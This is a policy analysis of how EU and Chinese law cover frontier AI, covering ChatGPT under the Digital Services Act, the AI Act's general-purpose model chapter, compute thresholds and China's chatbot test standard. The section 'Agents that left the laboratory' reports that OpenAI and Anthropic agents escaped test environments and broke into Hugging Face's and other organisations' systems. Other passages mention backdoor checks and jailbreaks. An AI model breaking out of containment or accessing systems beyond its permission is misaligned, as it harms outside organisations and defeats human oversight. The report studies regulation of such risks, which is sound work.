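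### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

The published user numbers cover only searches, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. Because ChatGPT triggers searches automatically, two people who ask about the side effects of the same drug might get different kinds of answers. One might include links to medical sites while the other comes from the model alone, and only the first is clearly a search result.

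The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not seem to have separated its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 of the Digital Services Act could cover the chat function, because it applies to a service and its "related systems". There is precedent for a narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messaging.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it does not use the web, because its model stores knowledge much like an index. This seems doubtful, since a model answering from its weights does not search any website. They are more convincing on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and publish for others. They argue that this part of ChatGPT is an online platform, because any registered user can find a public GPT much as they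 would find a video on YouTube.

Some other AI products, such as Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), come under the Act because they belong to a service that the Commission has already designated. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to request data to investigate whether AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, was already under investigation when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

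### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that one failure sets off others until the whole system is in trouble. The Digital Services Act uses the term without defining it. The CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, sorts the risks that the Act lists into four areas:

1. illegal content;
2. fundamental rights, including media freedom;
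3. civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being.

*Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) calls these values vaguely defined and contestable. The AI Act does define systemic risk, tying it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
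| What poses the risk | A service | A model |
| What brings it under the rules | 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, established by technical evaluation or a Commission decision |
| Where the risk comes from | The service's design, functioning and use | What the model is able to do |
| Who must act | The company that runs the service | The company that provides the model |
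| Example | A feed that shows a depressed teenager more and more videos about self-harm | A model that helps an amateur to attack a power grid |

A mediocre chatbot with 60 million European users would fall under the first meaning only, while a very capable model with a few thousand business customers could fall under the second only. ChatGPT's models can fall under both. Under *Recital 118* of the EU AI Act, a model that a company embeds in a designated platform or search engine comes under the Digital Services Act's risk framework. Regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

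The presumption saves a company from assessing the same risk twice, but its exception for uncovered risks is hard to apply because the Digital Services Act covers so much. Suppose OpenAI puts a model into ChatGPT that is very good at finding flaws in software. Helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers affects public security, which is on the Digital Services Act's list. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act covers the risk and that it has met its duties under the AI Act. The Commission could answer that a yearly assessment of a search engine would probably never test for this. The recital does not settle the matter. The presumption also holds until somebody identifies an uncovered risk, and it gives the company less reason to look for one.

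The confusion probably does little practical damage. A recital guides interpretation but does not create binding duties. This one applies only "to the extent" that a company embeds a model in a designated service, so it should not exempt the same model when OpenAI sells it to other developers. The same Commission department supervises both platforms and general-purpose models, and its officials are unlikely to mistake one meaning for the other. The shared wording may even help them slightly, since harm to ChatGPT's users is evidence about the service and sometimes about the model. The confusion is more useful to companies, which can cite one assessment as a reason not to do another.

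### The enforcement record

The Commission's decisions so far suggest that it started with the easier cases. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. Officials could establish all of this without examining how X ranks posts.

The Commission issued its first decision under the risk-assessment rules on 28 May 2026, against the online marketplace Temu. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators that works with the Commission, describes the finding as a failure to assess the risk of illegal products diligently. The Commission also fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for similar failures, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. These cases required more judgement than the one against X, but an unsafe toy is still easier to recognise than a harmful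 ranking system.

A case about a ranking system followed on 6 November 2026. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's "For You" feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social network (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators thought it had analysed them poorly and taken inadequate precautions. TikTok can still contest the findings.

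The TikTok case is the best evidence of the Commission's competence on algorithms, because the investigators had to understand a recommender system well enough to criticise the company's analysis of it. The case also took a long time, as the Commission opened its first TikTok investigation, which included rabbit holes, in February 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts the usual length of an investigation at 18 to 24 months. A chatbot's developer might replace its model several times in that period. *Searching for Answers* also warns that the Commission, as a political body, is exposed to American pressure over its treatment of American companies.

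The European Board for Digital Services drew on risk and audit reports from 23 platforms and two search engines for its second yearly survey, but the survey does not judge whether any company complied or single out good practices. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined how companies assessed risks to civic discourse and elections, and found that the second round of reports looked more like consolidation than learning. It recommends that companies publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether their precautions work.

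The audits should provide such a check, but the companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). An auditor can also follow the routine and still learn little if the company chose easy questions for its own assessment.

### From feeds to conversations

The work on rabbit holes should carry over to chatbots fairly well. In the TikTok case, the concern is that the feed shows more of whatever a user has lingered on. Over a long conversation, a chatbot could similarly pick up the user's mood and deepen it with each reply. To test for this, an investigator could write conversations for an imaginary teenager and count how often the replies get worse. Each conversation would need many runs, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. The European Board for Digital Services already mentions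 the effect of AI chatbots on minors' mental well-being as a concern.

Only some of the precautions that search engines take carry over to chatbots. Some search engines direct people who search for suicide or eating disorders towards professional help, and ChatGPT can do that too. Some also move doubtful pages further down the results instead of removing them. A chatbot that gives a single answer cannot do this because it has no list of results to reorder.

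The duties written specifically for recommender systems fit chatbots worst. Article 27 covers online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI has to disclose its parameters under that article. Article 38 covers search engines, but Olaizola Rosenblat shows how hard it is to apply to chatbots. A user can turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and open a temporary chat, which might count as the required option without profiling. But if she mentions her job, illness and politics, the chatbot will still use those details later in the same conversation. It would be much less useful if it forgot them, whereas a feed still works well in date order.

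The advertising archive required by Article 39 has a similar problem. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their products might be relevant. Article 39 requires disclosure of the main parameters used to target "particular groups" of users, and OpenAI could say that its hints describe conversations and not people. But an advertiser that asks to appear beside conversations about insomnia is reaching people who cannot sleep. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines that make the hints public.

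Researchers will also have less public data to collect. They can gather public posts from a social network and count how many people saw them, but most conversations with ChatGPT are private, and the model writes each answer anew. They can question the chatbot themselves, but its answers would not show what it tells other people. To learn that, they need internal data under the procedure for vetted researchers, and those records would be much more sensitive than a list of popular videos.

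The most useful duty for frontier AI may be the duty to assess risks before a launch. EDRi's *Enforcing the European Union's new digital platform laws* describes how TikTok introduced a programme in 2024 that paid users to watch videos, without first assessing its risks. The Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok permanently withdrew the programme from the EU. If the Commission treated a much stronger model in ChatGPT as a new feature with a critical effect on the risks, OpenAI would have to assess the model before Europeans could use it. That would be somewhat like the Chinese model filing, with the company doing the testing. The Commission could do this by interpretation alone, as it did with the search-engine label.

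An assessment of ChatGPT should also cover some kinds of deliberate misuse. Lorente and Gardhouse include instructions for fraud and weapons among the risks of illegal content, along with "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Testing for these takes different skills from studying a feed, because an investigator has to know what would help a criminal. The Commission got little practice in that from its cases about unsafe products or its case about rabbit holes.

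Even a good assessment would leave out many uses of the same model. The EU's threshold, like China's public-opinion trigger, depends on a service's public reach, so it misses models that a developer uses only internally. A criminal could also reach ChatGPT's model through another company's product, and if that product had fewer than 45 million European users, the Act would not require anyone to assess the product's systemic risks.

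## How the EU AI Act added general-purpose models to a law about uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models as well as services, though the European Commission did not originally plan to regulate models. Its proposal of April 2021 followed the EU's much older safety rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* describes product safety as the core of the law and the provisions on general-purpose models as a later addition that departs from it. Product safety rules therefore shaped the EU's law on frontier AI more than earlier algorithm rules did.

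Under product-safety law, a manufacturer works out what could go wrong when people use a product as intended. It then meets the legal requirements, usually by following a technical standard, and declares that the product conforms. It can then sell the product throughout the EU, while national authorities watch for dangerous goods. The 2021 proposal applied much the same procedure to AI systems.

Treating AI as a product had a legal advantage. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and Kaminski and Selbst explain that the treaties leave internal security to the member states but let the EU regulate its internal market. A product law fitted that power easily, whether or not it suited AI. The choice also meant that the institutions involved oversee products on a market, and the Act gives people no individual right of redress.

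The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, imposed heavy duties on high-risk ones, required some disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and left the rest alone. Software that screens job applicants would be high-risk, for example, but a spam filter would not. A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intended, as described in its instructions and sales materials.

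That works well for screening software. The company advertises a product that ranks applicants, and hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, so the company has to manage the product's risks, document it and allow for human oversight before selling it.

A large language model has no single purpose. It can rank job applicants, mark exams, write malware or plan a holiday, and its developer may not advertise any of these uses specifically. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that such a model does not easily fit any of the risk categories. If the Act had classified models by every possible use, nearly all large models would have been high-risk, and developers would have had to assess uses they had never heard of. If it had considered only advertised uses, most models would have been left out, and the duties would have fallen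 on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool, perhaps a small firm that had never seen the training data.

### From the 2021 warnings to the 2023 deal

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and other respondents raised this problem in the public consultation of August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France pressed the question during 2022 and proposed handling general-purpose models separately from other AI systems.

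The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much. Under that position, providers of general-purpose systems would take on some of the duties for high-risk systems, and the Commission would work out later how to apply them.

The Parliament went further on 14 June 2023 with a text that defined "foundation models" as well as general-purpose AI systems and gave them their own tiered rules. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members of parliament involved, said the aim was to cover the whole chain from developer to user, so that developers would have to deal with problems such as language bias early on, whatever the final application.

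The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. General-purpose AI was one of the most controversial subjects, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted the Parliament's approach. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. They dropped the term "foundation model" but kept separate rules for general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for the most powerful.

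This was layering, as the grid predicts for the EU, although the new rules were added to a draft rather than to a law in force. The Council's version would have extended the high-risk duties to a new kind of product. The final version left those duties nearly intact and added a new chapter, probably because this avoided reopening two years of agreement on the rest.

The EU was also lucky that the AI Act was still being negotiated when ChatGPT appeared, because negotiators could add a new category for general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act was already law, so the Commission later had to fit ChatGPT into the existing category of search engines. If negotiators had finished the AI Act in the summer of 2022, it would have been a law about uses, and the EU would have needed another full legislative procedure to regulate the models.

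### Definition, threshold and duties

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other companies' systems. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. That exception attracted little public attention until the summer of 2026.

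The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion of these operations a second, would take less than 12 days to do that many. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models.

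A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
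| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protections | No | No | Yes |

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply until formal standards exist. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

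The AI Office, inside the Commission, is the only body that enforces this part of the law. It employed more than 125 people by July 2026 and has a unit for the risks of the most capable models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to dangers. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

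### Did the law adapt?

Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the gap in the draft law was known from 2021 and that ChatGPT only made it politically impossible to ignore. He rejects the common story that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators and exposed an obsolete law. In his account, legislators closed the gap by revising the draft and creating an office that can keep refining the rules. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he is partly defending his own work. But the dates support him, since the Slovenian and French proposals came before ChatGPT and the Council had practically settled its position by the time ChatGPT appeared.

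His account is weaker on how much ChatGPT changed. Only the mild version of the rules, which left the details for later, can be shown to predate it. The strict tier appeared in the Parliament's text more than six months later, when ChatGPT was already famous. Without the pressure ChatGPT created, the EU might well have adopted the Council's version.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make the main objection to the result in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input. A technologically neutral law sets requirements without favouring one technique over another. They argue that the 2021 draft was close to this ideal because it regulated systems by their purpose rather than by how they were built. The general-purpose chapter identifies models by the amount of computation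 used to train them, which ties it to one way of making AI.

They add that the Act assumes a simple chain, in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system. Real products often combine several models, some of them trained on the outputs of others. Agents also fit the Act poorly. An office assistant that reads email and makes payments is not on the list of high-risk uses, and much of its risk depends on which accounts its owner, rather than the model's developer, lets it use.

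The added chapter departs from the Act's use-based logic, but this seems a fairly small complaint on its own. Legislators departed from that logic because it had failed for one kind of product, and the two parts of the law complement each other in places. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model can hardly document the tool's risks without information about the model, which the new chapter requires the developer to supply. Whether the compute threshold still identifies the right models matters more.

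### Compute when pretraining matters less

In 2023 the amount of computation used in training was a good guide to what a model could do, because developers improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more data. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to become a poor proxy for risk as other methods of improving models advance, though how poor depends on the method.

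Further training after pretraining weakens the compute threshold the least. Developers now improve models a great deal through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The compute used for this should count toward the threshold, because the Act counts cumulative training compute and its recitals include later stages such as fine-tuning. The threshold is weakened only because a given number of operations may now produce a more capable model than it did in 2023.

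Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, weakens the compute threshold more. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^24. The small model may keep much of the large one's skill. Unless officials add the large model's training to the total, the small model is at a tenth of the threshold, and the developer has no reason to notify anybody about it.

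A count of training operations leaves out all computation after training. A model that works for an hour will often solve problems that it cannot solve in a second, and so will a team of copies that check one another's work.

The threshold also becomes too broad as computation gets cheaper. Only a handful of companies could reach it in 2024, but it will eventually cover models that are ordinary for their time.

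These defects are real, but the compute threshold is one of the easiest parts of the Act to change. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect without new legislation unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate individual distilled models, though it has to learn of them first, most obviously through alerts from the scientific panel. The exact figure hardly matters for the largest developers, whose best models are presumably far above it. The misfit argument depends on categories that are hard to change, and the Act's treatment of agents is a better example, because changing a number would not settle who is responsible for an agent's permissions.

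The flexibility that Uuk praises has a drawback for companies. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes the regulatory environment less stable.

### Layers that move at different speeds

The duties for high-risk AI, the oldest part of the AI Act, will be the last to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone them, and the amendments were in the Act's consolidated text by July 2026.

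| Part of the Act | Origin | Applies from | Main enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | 2021 proposal | February 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | Amendments of 2022 and 2023 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2021 proposal | 2027 instead of August 2026 | National authorities |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2021 proposal | 2028 instead of August 2027 | National authorities |

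When a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large model, the AI Office can already question the model's developer and evaluate the model. But the firm does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties for the tool, even though the tool is what might reject somebody unfairly. In 2021 the Commission intended nearly the opposite, with duties on the use and none on the model.

Part of the reason is that the high-risk duties depend on institutions borrowed from product safety. They need authorities in every member state and technical standards written by private European standards bodies, whereas the general-purpose chapter needed one office and one code. Meyers and colleagues found in November 2025 that many states had not yet named their authorities and that the Commission was still consulting on how to apply the high-risk rules.

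The high-risk duties relied most on existing institutions, yet they were the slowest part of the law to take effect. This counts against the idea that old institutions speed up new rules, but the comparison is not quite fair. The chapter on general-purpose models concerns a few dozen companies, while the high-risk duties affect employers, banks, schools and manufacturers across Europe, all of which had reasons to ask for more time.

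### Agents that left the laboratory

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests. The AI Office's new powers took effect on 2 August.

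The Commission was already in talks with both companies by then, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It next asked more than 30 AI companies for information about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

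By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The obstacle is the research exemption in Article 2(8), under which the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Both companies were testing when their agents escaped, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

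In reply, the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. It also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main pretraining run until the model is retired.

The second reply does not settle the matter. Pistillo (2025) warns in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, that a duty covering a model's whole life still applies only to models that the Act covers. If OpenAI never released its research model, someone could argue that the duties never began.

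Pistillo's reading falls between those of the Commission and its critics. He thinks the Act covers a model that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. He thinks it doesn't cover testing before that internal use begins. On this view, whether the Act applied to the model when it attacked Hugging Face depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using it for ordinary work, which only OpenAI knows well.

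The Act is also harder to apply to testing outside the Union. It covers a system that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", and a company testing in California could deny doing that. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market, not "putting into service". The Commission can point to Recital 97, under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital is not binding by itself.

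The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as the temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI meant them to stay inside the laboratory, so this exception is difficult to apply to a model that escapes. The term "intended purpose" also made the 2021 proposal unsuitable for large models.

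GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case if it was already on the European market, because the research exemption ends once a model is placed on the market. But an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

Uuk told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, thinks that a broad reading of the exemption would require updating the law, and that a promise to judge case by case does not give enough legal certainty. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, doubts that the AI Office could keep a model off the European market in any case, but Soares reports that the Office can ask a provider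 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Both may be right, since a request backed by a fine puts strong pressure on a company but does not by itself remove a model from the market.

The incidents are good evidence of misfit, but the misfit has a different source than in China. The Chinese filing rules start from public opinion, while the EU's Act starts from goods on a market, which is why the Brussels legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, quoted by Soares, calls it "product legislation". Product law had little reason to look inside the factory, because a defective toaster harms hardly anyone before it reaches a shop. But a model that can hack may do damage before anyone has decided to sell it.

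It is less clear whether legislators should have foreseen this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the December deal, it disclosed that it had already had the model for six months. Negotiators could therefore have known that companies keep strong models in-house for a long time. But a model hacking other companies on its own was not a familiar danger in 2023, and the exemption served to leave researchers alone. It looks more like a reasonable choice that turned out badly than a refusal to adopt a better design. If the EU now kept the exemption unchanged, knowing what happened, that would be the more serious kind of path dependence.

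The Commission might avoid part of the problem through the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to report serious incidents and reassess risks afterward, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether they kept those promises. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was also reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

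## What regulators learned to test

The AI Office needs skilled staff to judge OpenAI's account of an escaped agent, and Chinese officials need similar skills to question a chatbot before its launch. In 2022 Chinese officials reportedly knew so little about recommendation algorithms that ByteDance's staff had to explain them in metaphors. By November 2025 China had a national standard that sets how many questions a company must put to its chatbot, which subjects they must cover and how many answers may go wrong.

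That looks like the competence the capacity argument predicts. How much of it would help with frontier AI depends on what the test measures.

### The test behind the model filing

The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025, English translation), mainly targets services that meet the public-opinion trigger. It is formally only "recommended", but providers have to submit their keyword lists and test questions when they file, which makes it a requirement in practice, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

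The company carries out most of the checks itself. The main ones, with their numbers, are these:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
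| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

To run these checks, the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. It also writes three banks of questions and updates them every month. One has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers, one has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and one has at least 500 that it should not refuse.

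The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer is a clever safeguard against evasion. The easiest way to pass a safety test is to refuse everything, and a Chinese developer has good reason to make its chatbot change the subject whenever somebody mentions politics. The standard therefore requires the bank to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A chatbot fails if it refuses more than one in twenty of the sampled questions.

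If every company met the standard's minimum, the 133 services that the CAC added to its list in September and October 2026 together came with about 400,000 test questions and 1.3 million keywords. Officials cannot be reading much of that, so they presumably sample it and rely on the questions they ask the model themselves during the filing.

### The 31 risks

An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks, which the standard sorts into five groups.

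| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
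| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Three of the 31 risks are political in a narrow sense: incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. Including terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other governments also restrict, would make five. Political censorship is therefore a fairly small part of the list, but it counts for more in the test because the minimum number of questions per risk is two and a half times as high in the first two groups as in the rest.

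Nearly all 31 risks concern the content of an answer. None mentions malware, biological or chemical weapons, deception, or an AI system that escapes human control. A careful company might put a question about nerve gas under terrorism, national security, or the item for other illegal content, but the standard does not require one.

The pass mark would also be far too low for such questions. Suppose 50 of a company's 2,000 questions concern a single risk. A model that answered all 50 badly would lose about 2.5 percentage points on average and could still pass comfortably. That failure rate may be tolerable for regional insults, but even one good set of instructions for growing a pathogen would be unacceptable.

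A more basic limit is that a question bank can show whether a chatbot will give a forbidden answer, but not what the model can do. The standard includes nothing like the test needed to learn whether a model can break into a company's network. A tester would have to build a practice network, give the model tools and several hours, and probably remove its safeguards first.

The list clearly builds on older internet rules. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, published the standard's forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2024. That document defined "illegal and unhealthy information" using 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types from the CAC's rules on online content. An AI company therefore filters its training data for material that the CAC had already told websites to avoid. CSET, a Georgetown University research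 centre that translated the documents, thinks they mostly reflect the leadership's worry about objectionable output. This is good evidence for the misfit argument, although the list also covers matters beyond the older concerns, such as trade secrets and bad medical advice.

### Who built the test

The registry's staff seem to have played little part in writing the standard. Its drafters include a state institute for electronics standards, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and several universities, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Most of the state bodies had worked on cybersecurity or technical standards long before anyone filed an algorithm. The expertise behind the model test therefore comes more from China's cybersecurity establishment, and its long practice in policing content, than from the registry.

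Some of the standard's requirements concern cybersecurity rather than forbidden content. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They must also audit the open-source components they use, watch for attacks through the model's input, and separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. After an important update, they must repeat the safety assessment in-house. This partly addresses the problem that officials hear about very few model updates, although the company is assessing itself.

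These skills would be useful with frontier AI, but testing lags behind the written rules. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. 央广网, the website of China's national radio, reported the remark in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A national standard already covered these subjects at least in part.

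Some evidence also suggests that the regulators learned from experience. A companion standard on data annotation, the labelling work that teaches a model what to say, originally required that 30% of annotations concern safety. The final version cut that share to 3% but added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk. This is much easier for companies to meet and probably a better rule, since a fixed share would have forced a developer to produce more safety examples whenever it annotated data to improve anything else.

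Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that it had found no public text of the final standards on annotation or training data, although both had taken effect in November. CSET also doubted how closely companies would follow the rules while rushing to release new models.

### A sentence that disappeared

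The 2024 forerunner did mention frontier risks. Its general provisions told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of generative AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Companies had to submit an assessment based on this document when they filed, so frontier risks were part of the filing process for a while.

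TC260 dropped the passage from the draft national standard in May 2024 and did not restore it in the final text, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which does not give a reason. One possible explanation is that the final standard pairs its requirements with a method of checking them, and the passage came with no test, sample or pass mark. Another is that Beijing did not yet take the danger seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, says that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind American ones.

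The committee had named the risks but left them out of the text that mattered. This is a less serious case of path dependence than it first appears, because the committee gave up a sentence of advice, not a working test. Tests for such abilities were at an early stage everywhere, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) still described the field as immature eighteen months later. The omission will be harder to excuse if the next edition of the standard repeats it.

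### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

TC260 covered the frontier risks dropped from the standard in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and has updated each September since. The framework lists risks and suggests remedies, and compliance is voluntary.

Version 1.0 of the framework warned that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain and that people might lose control of advanced systems. Version 2.0, from 2025, covered both dangers in more depth. Sheehan and Singer highlight its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework suggests keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training. It also suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations to guard against loss of human control. Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese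 discussion of the risks of open-weight models, although it suggests little more than better assessment to address them.

The change most relevant to the misfit argument is in how the framework grades risk. The criteria in the 2021 recommendation rules leave out how capable an algorithm is. Version 2.0 of the framework addresses this by proposing the level of intelligence as a factor, alongside the nature of the application and its scale. Ten days after publishing the framework, the committee that oversees these standards invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

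Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, the CAC's data and technology support centre and several companies. 央广网 reports that it covers risks in data, algorithms, models, applications and the supply chain, and puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

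Checks by outside bodies would improve on the present test, but their value will depend on whether those bodies look for more than the 31 risks.

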